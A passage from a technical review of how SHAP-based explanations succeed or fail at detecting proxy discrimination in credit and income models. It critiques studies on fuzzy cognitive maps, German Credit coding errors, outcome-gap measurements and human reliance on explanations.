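In German Credit, age ranks 11th. The features most closely associated with it are time in the current job, time at the current address and housing, which together account for only about 10% of the total importance. The state of the applicant's checking account, which has little association with age, accounts for 25%. Those three features could still provide some information about age, but the forest does not rely on them as heavily as it relies on marital status and relationship in Adult.

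### Turning SHAP values into a bias score

Grau and colleagues used a fuzzy cognitive map to measure the bias that might travel through other columns. A fuzzy cognitive map is a network of concepts joined by weighted links, and each concept has a level of activation that changes step by step. Researchers usually build such maps to explore how a complex system might respond to a change, and the weights normally represent causal effects. *Modeling Implicit Bias with Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (Nápoles, Grau and colleagues, 2021) adapted the method to bias. There, every column of the dataset is a concept, and the weight of each link is the association between two columns. The link from sex to occupation therefore has the same weight as the link from occupation to sex, and neither represents a causal effect.

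Let *A* be the list of activations and *W* the table of associations. The map updates the activations with the rule

$$A^{(t+1)}=\phi\,\frac{A^{(t)}W}{\lVert A^{(t)}W\rVert}+(1-\phi)\,A^{(0)}$$

At each step, a concept receives the activation of every concept linked to it, multiplied by the weight of the link. The rule then divides all the results by the square root of the sum of their squares, so that their squares add up to 1. The map's setting φ, which is unrelated to the SHAP values written with the same letter earlier, controls how the rule mixes these scaled results with the starting activations. If φ is 0, the activations stay at their starting values, and if φ is 1, the starting values drop out of the formula after the first step.

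In the original version, the user chose which unprotected features to activate. Grau and colleagues replaced this choice with the SHAP values of one person at a time. If a protected attribute starts near zero and ends much higher, they interpret the increase as implicit bias, meaning that other features encode an attribute that seemed irrelevant.

The experiment ran the map for two people in each dataset, one from each outcome class. In German Credit, sex, age and foreign-worker status all started at 0.02 or less and rose. In Adult, for the person with the higher income, sex rose from almost zero to about 0.30 with φ at 0.8, while race rose from 0.05 to 0.14. For the other person, sex again started near zero and ended about twice as high as race, as the second most active of the 14 concepts.

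The map also discards the direction of each feature's effect. Race lowered the first person's predicted probability of a high income by 0.06, yet its concept started with a positive activation. A feature that raised the probability by 0.06 would have started at the same level.

### Why small values rise

A map with only two concepts shows how much of the increase comes from the update rule. Suppose the concepts are sex and relationship, starting at their average SHAP values in Adult, 0.014 and 0.055. Suppose also that φ is 0.8 and that each concept links to itself with weight 1, since every column is perfectly associated with itself.

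With the real association of 0.65, the sum for sex is 0.014 + 0.65 × 0.055 = 0.050, and the sum for relationship is 0.055 + 0.65 × 0.014 = 0.064. Dividing by the length of the vector they form, 0.081, raises the value for sex to 0.61. After one step, the activation of sex is therefore 0.8 × 0.61 + 0.2 × 0.014 = 0.49, which is 35 times its starting value of 0.014.

Now suppose that sex and relationship have no association. Sex receives only its own 0.014. Dividing that by the length of the pair, 0.057, gives 0.25, and the result is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.014 = 0.20. The score for sex has risen fourteenfold even though sex has no proxy. The table also includes a weak association and the result after 20 steps.

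| Association between sex and relationship | Sex at the start | After 1 step | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| 0.65 | 0.014 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

The rule rescales the list of activations to a length of about 0.8, whatever its starting length. SHAP values in these datasets are mostly a few hundredths, so nearly all of them grow. With only two concepts, the map also barely distinguishes a weak proxy from a strong one after 20 steps. Link strengths matter more in a larger map, because the concepts share a fixed total.

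These figures assume that each concept has a link to itself, which the two papers leave unclear. Their tables list an association of 1 between each protected attribute and itself, which suggests that the links exist. But a small example that Nápoles and colleagues use to introduce the rule sets them to zero, as does the standard definition given in *Advancing Explainable AI with Causal Analysis in Large-Scale Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2024). Without self-links, a concept with no associations would fall to 0.003 instead of rising to 0.20. In the two-concept map, however, any association, even 0.01, would lift sex to 0.78 after one step, because the strength of the only link cancels out when the rule divides by the length. Sex would then fall back to 0.21 in the second step. With or without self-links, a rise from a small SHAP value is poor evidence of a strong proxy.

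### What the score measures

When φ is 1, the final scores depend only on the associations between columns, not on the self-links or the starting values. Nápoles and colleagues show that the rule is then the same as power iteration, a standard method for finding a matrix's dominant eigenvector. Here, that eigenvector is a list of activations whose proportions stay the same when the matrix multiplies it. A column scores high if it has strong associations with other columns that also have strong associations.

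Nápoles and colleagues confirmed this on German Credit. In each of three scenarios, they activated the features most associated with one protected attribute: age, foreign-worker status or sex. They ran each scenario with 20 random sets of starting values. With φ at 1, every run ended at the same point, and sex scored highest even when they activated the proxies for age.

Sex scored about 0.22, which the researchers describe as an amount of bias. But the squares of the 20 columns' scores must add up to 1, so if all the scores were equal, each would be 1/√20, which is also about 0.22. The score means only that sex is about as well connected as a typical column. Because the squares must add up to 1, the scores cannot all be close to zero, even in a dataset where no group is worse off.

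The researchers also point out that lowering φ from 1 to 0.6 reduces the score for sex to 0.11 in one scenario. They suggest that someone who wants to halve the bias could therefore rely on 60% of the correlation patterns in the data. However, φ is a setting of the map, so changing it alters the score but not the data, the lending model or the decision on any applicant.

Grau and colleagues used values of φ below 1, so their results also depend slightly on the SHAP values. The average SHAP values in Adult form a vector of length 0.13. With φ at 0.8, the rule multiplies this vector by 0.2, so the starting values contribute a length of about 0.025 at each step, compared with 0.8 from the associations. In the original paper, the starting values were random numbers up to 1, and φ gave them a real influence. SHAP values are too small to have such an influence unless someone rescales them first.

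In Adult, the association table alone almost predicts the scores. Sex's associations with the other 13 columns add up to 2.51 and race's to 1.25, a ratio of two to one. Grau and colleagues' scores for the first person, 0.30 for sex and 0.14 for race, have nearly the same ratio, although race started with a much higher SHAP value than sex. The result was similar for the second person, whose SHAP values were different. If all 14 columns were equally active, each would score about 0.21, so sex is more connected than average and race is less connected.

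This makes the map at best a rough measure of proxy capacity, with little information about proxy use. It counts the link between race and native country in full, though the forest hardly uses native country. It also ignores outcomes, which Nápoles and colleagues regard as an advantage because past decisions may themselves be biased. But this means the map cannot show that anyone was treated worse. If someone replaced every loan decision in the dataset with a coin toss, the scores at φ = 1 would stay the same, and those at φ = 0.8 would change only through the SHAP values, which have little effect.

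The map follows chains of links, such as from sex to occupation to working hours, but each link describes just two columns. It therefore cannot detect information that only a combination of columns reveals, although Grau and colleagues argue that it captures higher-order associations, meaning those that involve several features at once. In the town with two single-sex schools, for example, the association between each pair of school, leaving date and sex is zero, so the map would have no links between them.

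Running the map on two people per dataset adds little support, and some details are puzzling. The forest gave one German Credit applicant a 37% probability of being a bad risk, against an average of 30%. At the usual cut-off of 50%, this applicant would count as a good risk, but the researchers describe the person as a correctly classified bad one. In Adult, race moved the predictions for the two people by 0.06 and 0.09. If race really moves predictions by only 0.004 on average, fewer than one person in ten can have a shift as large as 0.06, so drawing two such people at random would be surprising.

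The paper's closing remarks on Adult also conflict with its results. They describe sex as independent for the second person and race as having a high implicit influence, but the scores show sex near the top and race well below it. The researchers may have swapped the two names. The association table confirms the order in the scores, since sex has an association of 0.65 with relationship, while race's strongest association is 0.41, with the least important feature.

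### Whether age or sex comes out worse

The experiment also tested whether conclusions about bias depend on how analysts encode the features. In German Credit, the map gave age a higher score than sex. Two earlier papers by members of the same team had found the opposite. Grau and colleagues attribute the reversal to their clustering step, which sorts ages into groups automatically. They warn that a malicious decision-maker could choose whichever method gave the more convenient answer.

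Clustering is probably not the main reason for the reversal, though the warning is reasonable. Nápoles and colleagues had measured the association between a numeric and a categorical column with R-squared, the share of the variation in the numbers that the categories explain. R-squared is the square of a correlation, so it is much smaller than the other measures in the table for a relationship of the same strength. Age and time in the current job had an R-squared of 0.17, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.41. The newer method gives 0.37, so the association hardly changed when measured on a common scale.

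Most columns in German Credit are categorical. Age is numeric, so the older method shrank most of its associations, but only a few of the associations involving sex. The effect is clear from the sum of each attribute's associations with the other 19 columns, which roughly indicates how high the attribute will score in the map.

| Method for mixed pairs | Age, sum of associations | Sex, sum of associations |
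|---|---|---|
| R-squared (older paper) | 1.03 | 1.44 |
| Square root of R-squared | about 2.6 | about 1.9 |
| Clustering and Cramér's V (newer paper) | 2.27 | 2.02 |

Taking the square root puts age ahead, even without sorting people into groups. The experiment therefore shows that the map is sensitive to the measure of association. It is much less clear that encoding age as groups changed the conclusion.

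In the other earlier paper, *A fuzzy-rough uncertainty measure to discover bias encoded explicitly or implicitly*, Nápoles and Koutsoviti Koumeri (2021) removed one feature at a time and calculated how much harder it became to tell good credit risks from bad ones. Removing sex raised their uncertainty measure by 0.22 and removing age raised it by 0.11, which they took as evidence of more explicit bias related to sex than to age. The increase indicates how much a column helps to separate the classes when all the others are available. Like a SHAP value, it can be low because another column contains the same information, a limitation they acknowledge.

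They also compared outcomes between the groups directly, which ranked age first. Favourable outcomes were 20.2 percentage points less common for people under 25 than for older people, and 13.5 points less common for women than for men. Nápoles and colleagues also turned to outcomes when a version of their map with a separate concept for each age group gave a different worst-off group from another study. They defended their result by counting the good and bad credits at each age, which answered the question without SHAP or the map. Their counts show that 37% of people under 30 were bad risks, compared with 26% of everyone else.

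### Errors in the German Credit data

A more basic problem with the figures for sex in German Credit is that the dataset doesn't reliably record sex. German Credit was the third most widely used dataset in fairness research, after Adult and COMPAS, in the survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022). Its usual version has a single column for sex and marital status, in which single men share a code with women who are married, divorced or separated, although the accompanying documentation describes each code as applying to only men or only women. A corrected version, *South German Credit* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 2019), warns of "severe errors in the coding information" in the old one. It explains what the codes mean, but the men and women who share a code still can't be told apart.

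Nápoles and colleagues extracted sex from this column, as many others have done, and Grau and colleagues analysed it as a protected attribute too. The associations of sex with housing (0.23), time in the current job (0.22) and number of dependants (0.20) may therefore partly reflect marital status. The difference of 13.5 percentage points between women and men is unreliable for the same reason. Nobody can pick out the single men in these data, so the finding from the map with separate groups that single men are among those facing the most bias is also unreliable. Fabris and colleagues call experiments that use sex from German Credit "noisy at best". *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) still divides the applicants into men and women according to the old codes.

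The documentation also reverses the codes for foreign workers, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers appear to be German. Swapping the two labels does not change the SHAP values or associations in the tables, but it would affect any statement about which group is worse off.

The age column has no such error, so the ranking of age remains usable. But the loans date from 1973 to 1975, and the records include only people who received credit from the bank. The sample also contains a far higher share of bad loans than the bank really had. Even a correct analysis would reveal little about lending today or about the applicants the bank turned away.

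Adult is more reliable on this point because trained interviewers asked people for the information, including their sex. But the survey is from 1994, and Fabris and colleagues note that the accuracy and fairness of models are sensitive to the arbitrary $50,000 income threshold. With another threshold, the features might rank differently.

### Later work by the same researchers

Two members of the team have since worked on reducing bias. In *Mitigating implicit and explicit bias in structured data without sacrificing accuracy*, Hoitsma, Nápoles and colleagues (2024) gave some training records more weight than others. They report that this removed all explicit bias and up to 77% of implicit bias in real datasets, without reducing accuracy. How much the method would help the people affected depends on whether the measure of implicit bias tracks differences in their outcomes. The experiment with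 the map shows that such a score can be high or low without reflecting outcomes.

The group still includes the map when describing its work. A section by Nápoles in *AI in Support of Diversity and Inclusion* (Güven, Nápoles and colleagues, 2025), an overview of research at Tilburg University, describes it as an algorithm that quantifies implicit bias by exploring all the pathways between protected and unprotected features. The section's example is the number of years a person has worked, which can stand in for age. This is a good example of a proxy, but a strong association between the two columns would be enough to identify it.

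### The part of the conclusion that survives

Grau and colleagues' central claim can be supported without the map. In Adult, the association table shows that relationship, marital status and occupation carry information about sex, and the SHAP values show that the forest relies heavily on all three. A low SHAP score for sex therefore does not rule out bias.

A simplified calculation indicates how much the score could miss. Suppose the model is linear, the two groups are the same size, and each feature is a yes-or-no column that applies to half the population. A feature that adds *b* to the score then has a mean absolute SHAP value of *b*/2, and its association with the group equals the difference between the two groups' shares. Its contribution to the outcome gap is *b* times that difference, so

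$$\text{contribution to gap} = 2\times\text{mean absolute SHAP value}\times\text{association}$$

In the neighbourhood example, this gives 2 × 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.24, the correct gap. With the figures from Adult, it gives:

| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP value | Association with sex | Contribution to gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.014 | 1 | 0.028 |
| Relationship | 0.055 | 0.65 | 0.072 |
| Marital status | 0.066 | 0.46 | 0.061 |
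| Occupation | 0.040 | 0.42 | 0.034 |

If the three proxies all favoured the same sex, they would together contribute about 17 percentage points, six times as much as the sex column itself. If marital status worked in the opposite direction from the other two, the three together would contribute only about 4 points. The experiment does not meet the conditions for example because the forest is not linear and relationship has more than two categories. More importantly, neither table records the direction of any effect. Finding the actual gap requires comparing the forest's predictions for men and women, which Grau and colleagues did not do.

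## Measured outcome gaps beside low importance scores

Papanikou and colleagues trained random forests to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and measured how much more often the forests predicted this for men than for women. Besides the Adult dataset, they used 2023 census records for 203,278 people in California and 20,970 in Louisiana. They then removed the sex column, retrained the forests and measured the gap again.

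| Data | Gap with the sex column | Difference in SHAP value of sex | Gap without the sex column | Share of gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.165 | 0.014 | 0.152 | 92% |
| California | 0.108 | 0.076 | 0.064 | 59% |
| Louisiana | 0.256 | 0.194 | 0.129 | 50% |

The third column is the difference between men's and women's average SHAP values for sex, among people whom the forest predicted to have a high income. It is a poor guide to the gap, since Adult has a larger gap than California but a SHAP difference less than a fifth as large. The SHAP difference more closely tracks how much the gap shrank when the researchers removed the sex column: 0.013 in Adult, 0.044 in California and 0.127 in Louisiana. This makes sense if SHAP measures how much the model uses that column. But three datasets are too few to establish a pattern, and LIME's scores for sex happened to rank the datasets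 in the same order as their gaps.

In Adult, removing sex made little difference because marital status and relationship took its place. Their SHAP contributions rose significantly, and they gave men the advantage that the sex column had given before. Removing sex did more in the California and Louisiana data, probably because those data have no relationship column and sex correlates mainly with occupation there. In California it nearly eliminated one gap, the difference in correct predictions between men and women who actually earned more than $50,000, which fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

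The California results for race come closest to the case that should worry an auditor. The forest predicted a high income 13.7 percentage points more often for White people than for Black people, yet among those with a favourable prediction, the average SHAP value of race was the same for both groups. Removing race reduced the gap only to 12.4 points. In the Adult dataset, removing race left the gap at about 10 points.

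Papanikou and colleagues take a more favourable view of explanations. They found that sex was among the features with the largest contributions in all three datasets, and that its contributions mostly favoured men. In a further test on COMPAS, the SHAP values of race and sex also favoured the groups with better outcomes. They conclude that when outcomes are unequal, explanations tend to show similar signs of unfairness, such as protected attributes that contribute differently to different groups. Most of their results support this conclusion, which is a reason not to dismiss SHAP as a warning sign. But every dataset had a large outcome gap, so the experiment could not show how often explanations suggest unfairness when there is no gap.

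The samples of explanations were also small, with 100 people per group and type of outcome in Adult and California, and 50 in Louisiana. If the SHAP values for sex had a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of a difference between two groups of 100 would be 0.007, half the difference in Adult. That difference was also unstable, at 0.032 among people whose favourable prediction was correct and 0.004 among those for whom it was wrong.

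### Why the credit moves

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, call this induced discrimination. It happened when the invented lender deleted the sex column and income took over the effect of sex. In their example, a clerk sets interest rates by salary and race and never looks at ZIP codes. A bank then trains a linear model on the clerk's decisions, with ZIP code as an input but not race.

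Suppose that salary is unrelated to race and ZIP code, and that the researchers have scaled every variable to a standard deviation of 1. If race had a coefficient of 1 and its correlation with ZIP code is *r*, ZIP code gets a coefficient of *r* in the new model. The groups' average ZIP code scores also differ by only *r* times the original difference in race, so the remaining gap in interest rates is *r*² times the clerk's gap. With a correlation of 0.9, 81% of the gap remains. With a correlation of 0.5, only a quarter remains, even though ZIP code has half the coefficient that race had. A rise in ZIP code's SHAP value therefore shows that the model is using ZIP code as a substitute for race, but it overstates how much of the gap remains.

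Grabowicz and colleagues confirmed the shift in simulations. As they increased a feature's correlation with the protected attribute, the feature's SHAP influence grew in the model that left the attribute out. They used only logistic regression, so the experiments do not show how far the effect extends to more flexible models, though results from Papanikou and colleagues suggest that random forests behave similarly.

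Their remedy is to train the model with the protected attribute and then average its effect out of every prediction. The invented lender, for example, would still give 3 points per thousand of income and 5 points per year in the job, but it would subtract 2 points from everyone instead of 4 from women. This would keep the effect of sex from being shifted onto income. The gap between women's and men's average scores would fall only from 64 points to 60, because the remedy doesn't change the original effect of income.

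Under this approach, those 60 points are acceptable if the law permits the link between income and sex. If salaries reflect discrimination, Grabowicz and colleagues recommend correcting them first and then applying the same method to the lending model. On the real datasets they tested, most competing methods produced smaller outcome gaps than theirs, usually with lower accuracy. Their method aims to preserve the influence of legitimate features, which can leave outcomes unequal.

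### A score of 0.010 for race

The more recent *FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) presents a code editor extension that lets developers check a dataset for bias before they build their own model. The extension trains a small neural network on the data and analyses the network's predictions. On the Adult dataset, race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, measured in log odds, compared with 0.891 for years of education and 0.690 for age. But the network's demographic parity ratio for race was 0.564, which indicates a large gap between racial groups.

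This ratio is the rate of favourable predictions in the less favoured group divided by the rate in the more favoured group. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. A ratio of 0.564 means the less favoured group receives about 56 favourable predictions for every 100 received by a more favoured group of the same size. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline from US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact.

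A rough calculation shows that the race column could not produce such a gap directly. Suppose the less favoured group makes up 15% of the population and the network predicts a high income for 20% of everyone else. A ratio of 0.564 then implies a rate of 11.3% for the less favoured group, a gap of 8.7 percentage points. If race shifted the log odds by the same amount for every member of that group, a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.010 would correspond to a shift of about 0.04, which would lower a probability of 20% by only 0.6 percentage points.

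Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari reasonably suggest that race influences the predictions through correlated features, but they do not identify which ones. The size of the gap is also uncertain because they calculated it from a sample of 500 people. With the same assumed shares, the smaller group would contain 75 people, and eight or nine of them would have received a favourable prediction. Three more favourable predictions in that group would raise the ratio to about 0.76.

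The tool also divides people into two groups by splitting each attribute's numeric values at zero. The Adult dataset has five racial categories, so at least one of the two groups must combine several of them. The results apply only to the tool's own network, and a developer who trains a different model on the same data may get a larger or smaller gap.

The paper's finding that the network discriminated against 96% of the people in the sample is much weaker evidence than the parity ratio. The tool varies a person's protected attributes, averages the predicted probabilities and measures the entropy, or uncertainty, of the result. It counts anything above 0.1 bits as discrimination. A network that gave someone a 30% chance of a high income regardless of race, sex, age or country would score 0.88 bits, and so count as discriminating, only because its prediction was uncertain.

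### Race in New York mortgages

The rank of a protected column can also depend on the type of model and the data used to train it. In *Shapley values and fairness* (2024), Giudici and Neelakantan analysed 157,269 mortgage applications made in New York in 2017. All met the initial requirements of government-backed mortgage programmes, but lenders declined about 6% of them. About 8% of the applicants were Black and the rest were White.

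Giudici and Neelakantan trained two models to predict which applications the lenders declined. In a logistic regression, race ranked first of seven features, with 34% of the total Shapley importance. In a random forest, it ranked last, with 3%. They then divided the applications at the median loan amount and trained a separate forest on each half:

| Random forest trained on | Rank of race | Share of total importance |
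|---|---|---|
| All loans | 7th of 7 | 3% |
| Smaller loans | 5th of 6 | 1% |
| Larger loans | 1st of 6 | 91% |

They describe this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which an association that exists within separate groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. On their reading, the forest appears fair overall but is biased for larger loans. An auditor who saw only the overall ranking would have missed that race dominates one of the other two rankings.

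But race was still associated with refusal when they combined the loans, even though its importance disappeared in one type of model. The correlation they report for the full dataset implies that lenders declined Black applicants about 4 percentage points more often than White applicants. The study is therefore better evidence that a feature can rank low despite a gap in the data than that the gap itself follows Simpson's paradox. Proxies are probably not the main explanation, since race's strongest correlation with any other feature was only 0.16, with loan type.

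The contrast between 1% and 91% may partly reflect random differences in training, because the three forests are different models. Each percentage is a share of one model's total importance, so race does not "explain" 91% of the refusals, despite the paper's wording. Race could have the same share in a model that barely distinguished between applicants.

Giudici and Neelakantan also found no significant correlation between the feature rankings for smaller and larger loans. With only six features, however, the rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so the test has almost no statistical power. They compared Shapley values by loan size rather than by race. They also did not report how often the forests predicted refusal for Black and White applicants, so the outcome gap in the forests' predictions is unknown.

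### What people notice in an explanation

Even when an explanation shows a proxy prominently, the reader still has to recognise it as a proxy. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do. They recruited participants online in the United States and kept the responses of 350 who passed the attention checks. Each participant saw a model's prediction to help them judge whether loan applicants would repay on time.

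The loans came from the lending website Prosper, but the researchers assigned each applicant an invented gender and made women less likely to repay. Some participants saw the applicant's gender, while others saw a university instead, which could be a women's college, and worked with a model that used the university as a proxy for gender. In both versions, the model approved three of every five men and two of every five women, a parity ratio of 0.67.

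About three-fifths of the participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. The researchers calculated these contributions by multiplying each numeric feature's coefficient by its normalised value, rather than by using SHAP. For a linear model, this gives the same result as interventional SHAP if normalising sets each feature's average to zero.

Participants judged ten applicants before the researchers mentioned fairness. They then all learned that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. Some of those who saw universities also learned how strongly each university was associated with women or men, while the others got only a general warning about proxies that used ZIP code and race as the example. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. The table gives the estimated effects, where "n.s." means not statistically significant.

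| What participants saw | What changed | Rating of the model's fairness (1 to 5) | Share citing unfairness as a reason to disagree | Parity ratio of their decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Explanation added | −0.89 | +33 points | −0.13 |
| University | Explanation added | +0.11 (n.s.) | −3 points (n.s.) | −0.10 |
| University, no explanation | Bias and correlations disclosed | −0.42 | +16 points | +0.06 (n.s.) |
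| University, with explanation | Bias alone disclosed | −0.43 | +3 points (n.s.) | +0.10 |
| University, with explanation | Bias and correlations disclosed | −0.66 | +22 points | +0.16 |

Many more participants noticed the bias when the chart showed gender, but the chart made no significant difference when it showed the university, even though it displayed this proxy and its contribution. In both cases, people with explanations made less equal decisions. They approved fewer women, by 13 percentage points when they saw gender and 7 when they saw the university, while their approval of men did not change significantly.

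The participants' comments suggest why. Without explanations, they relied on their own opinions of the universities, but with explanations, some accepted the model's judgement and wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". The chart gave them a reason for the refusal that sounded relevant to lending. People who generally trusted AI more were more likely to consider the model fair, but only when the bias worked through the university.

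Disclosing the correlations helped participants recognise the proxy. When they also saw explanations, disclosure led them to approve more women, but this mostly reversed the harm the explanations had caused. Compared with participants who received neither explanations nor disclosures, those who received both were better at recognising the bias, but their decisions were not significantly more equal, with a parity ratio only 0.03 higher. Some accepted the bias even after learning about it, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

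The experiment gives stronger evidence about explanations than about disclosure, because it compared separate groups with and without explanations on the same task. It measured the effects of disclosure by comparing the same people before and after they learned about the bias. Every participant was told, so practice could account for some of the change. Telling people that a model is unfair and then asking whether it is fair may also encourage the expected answer. The participants were not loan officers, and their data contained only one strong proxy, which is easier to spot than a combination of weak ones.

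### Further evidence from experiments with people

Other experiments also suggest that people judge a feature by whether it looks relevant. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schöffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked people to predict occupations from short biographies with AI help. When the explanations highlighted words clearly linked to gender and irrelevant to the job, participants more often overrode recommendations that followed gender stereotypes. When the highlighted words seemed relevant, participants relied on the AI in ways that reinforced stereotyped errors. A good proxy in a credit model, such as length of employment, usually seems relevant.

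More information about an unfair model may increase people's confidence in it. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, a July 2026 study with about 80 participants, compared three levels of explanatory detail. People were most likely to rate the unfair model as fair in the two conditions with the most detail. Those who saw everything also trusted the model more than those who saw the least, and they followed 89% of its errors, compared with 75% in the other conditions.

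Professional experience does not seem to solve the problem. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who oversaw an AI's advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. The experiment tested human oversight in general, so it provides little evidence about SHAP, but it makes it less likely that Goyal and colleagues' results apply only to amateurs.

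*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), a study of hate-speech detection, had more encouraging results. In a small experiment, some types of explanation helped people detect bias. Explanations of text can highlight the words that name a group, so this task may be closer to the loan experiment's gender condition than to its university condition.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, November 2026) reported on a chart that shows how much each feature contributes to the difference in the model's performance between ethnic groups, rather than to a prediction. An analyst could calculate this by shuffling one column at a time and measuring how much the difference changes. In principle, a proxy could have a long bar on such a chart even if the protected column had no bar.

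The researchers asked 48 people to make parole decisions alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with the recommendations plus the chart. The charts used random numbers, and the recommendations were equally favourable to all groups, so the experiment tested how people respond to such charts, not whether the charts identify bias correctly. For each person, the researchers measured the absolute difference between the shares of Black and White candidates denied parole, and did the same for men and women. These gaps were smallest with the chart, and the researchers concluded that the explanations made decisions fairer.

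However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart. An absolute difference between two percentages tends to be larger when each percentage comes from fewer decisions, even if the person has no bias. The last column of the table gives the average gap that would result from deciding every case by coin toss.

| Condition | Decisions | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Expected from coin tosses |
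|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 points | 22.9 points | 27.3 points |
| With recommendations | 16 | 18.8 points | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| With recommendations and chart | 32 | 14.4 points | 11.7 points | 14.0 points |

Coin tosses would produce almost the same improvement, which suggests that the unequal numbers of decisions could account for most or all of the result. Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation before the study that the unequal numbers did not matter. The experiment would need the same number of decisions in each condition to show whether this kind of chart helps people make fairer decisions.

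## Tests that bring the group back into the analysis

An auditor can check whether a model's outputs differ between groups by measuring the outcome gap. This requires only the outputs and each person's group, not the model, its inputs or any SHAP values.

The main difficulty is sampling error. If a lender approves about half of each group, the measured gap in approval rates has a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points with 1,000 people per group, and about 20 points with 50 per group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* argues that fixed thresholds, such as the four-fifths rule, therefore raise false alarms for small groups and miss real differences between large ones. It proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size and identifies a "no-power zone" in which a group is too small for the data to show unfairness.

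Two groups can have the same average score even when one group's scores are more spread out, so the auditor should also compare the final decisions.

A gap doesn't show where the difference comes from. The same thesis describes CONDOR, a method for rankings such as those of job applicants. It removes whatever the other columns explain from both the ranking and the protected attribute, then measures any association that remains. This can reveal that a model ranks similarly qualified people differently, but it counts any difference that runs through another column as explained. It would find no association in the neighbourhood example, because neighbourhood fully determines the score.

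### Dividing the gap among the features

Scott Lundberg, one of SHAP's inventors, proposed using SHAP values to find the source of a gap between groups. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, an article in SHAP's documentation, demonstrates the method. The auditor needs a sample of people, with each person's SHAP values and group. For each feature, the auditor averages the signed SHAP values within each group and subtracts one average from the other.

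These differences add up to the gap in average scores. By the efficiency property, each person's prediction is the overall average plus the sum of that person's SHAP values:

$$f(x)=\bar f+\sum_i \phi_i(x)$$

Averaging both sides within each group and subtracting gives

$$E[f\mid Z=0]-E[f\mid Z=1]=\sum_i\bigl(E[\phi_i\mid Z=0]-E[\phi_i\mid Z=1]\bigr)$$

The overall average is the same for both groups, so it cancels out. With interventional SHAP, the neighbourhood example gives:

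| Feature | Average SHAP value, group 0 | Average SHAP value, group 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neighbourhood | +0.12 | −0.12 | 0.24 |

The whole gap is attributed to neighbourhood and none to group, which is correct because the model uses only neighbourhood. Conditional SHAP would give each column 0.12, so the total would still be right, but half of it would be attributed to group, which the model ignores.

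The SHAP article tests the method on 10,000 simulated loan applicants, half of them women. Men and women are equally likely to default, so any difference in their predicted risk comes from errors added to the simulation. The table shows how the results changed with the errors.

| Error in the data | Women's predicted risk, compared with men's | Features with a difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same | None |
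| Women's incomes too low | Higher | Reported income |
| Too few late payments for women | Lower | Late payments |
| Too few defaults for women in the training labels | Same | None |
| Too few defaults, with a shopping score that correlates with sex | Lower | Shopping score |
| As above, with women's job histories too short | Same | Shopping score and job history, in opposite directions |
| As above, with sex as an input | Lower | Sex and job history |

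The faulty labels had no effect on the gap until the model received a proxy for sex. In the sixth row, the overall gap disappears because two errors offset each other, but the predicted risk is still too high for a woman with a short recorded job history and a shopping score typical of men.

In the last row, adding sex to the model moved the shopping score's entire share to sex but left job history's share unchanged. The article uses this to separate errors in the labels from errors in the features. The inference works in the simulation because men and women have the same true risk of default. In real data, the sex column could also pick up a true difference in risk. The article notes a similar limit for income, where the method gives the same result whether women's recorded incomes are wrong or women really earn less. The simulation also uses trees with only one split each, so the model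 adds up the effects of separate features, and dividing credit is harder when features interact.

Because the method compares averages, it can miss other differences between the groups. Mougan and colleagues give an example in which the score is *X*₁ − *X*₂. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. People whose two features are equal belong to group 1, and the rest belong to group 0. Everyone in group 1 scores 0, while half of group 0 scores 1 and the other half −1. Each feature's SHAP values have the same distribution in both groups, so the method finds no difference for either feature. But a lender who approved scores above 0.5 would approve half of group 0 and nobody in group 1. If the auditor applied the method to these decisions instead of the scores, it would attribute 0.25 to each feature, and the total would equal the 0.50 gap in approval rates.

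### The equal treatment inspector

Mougan and colleagues' equal treatment inspector is a classifier that predicts a person's group from all of that person's SHAP values together, except the one for the protected attribute. The auditor trains the inspector on one set of people and measures its AUC on another. The AUC is the chance that the inspector ranks a randomly chosen member of the group above a randomly chosen non-member. If a statistical test shows that the AUC exceeds 0.5, the audited model fails the researchers' standard of equal treatment, which requires the SHAP values to be independent of the group.

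This standard implies demographic parity. If the whole list of SHAP values is independent of the group, so is anything calculated from that list alone, including the prediction, which is the sum of the values plus a constant.

However, the proof applies only to the full list of SHAP values, and the inspector omits the protected attribute's value even if the model uses that attribute directly. If a model subtracted 4 points for women and otherwise used only features unrelated to sex, the inspector would get an AUC of 0.5 even though scores differed by sex. An auditor should therefore also check the protected attribute's SHAP value.

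An AUC of 0.5 may also mean that the inspector is too simple. Mougan and colleagues mostly use logistic regression, which would score 0.5 in the *X*₁ − *X*₂ example because it only adds up the effects of separate values. A decision tree could identify everyone's group in that example. In one of their experiments, seven types of inspector applied to the same model had AUCs ranging from 0.63 to 0.82.

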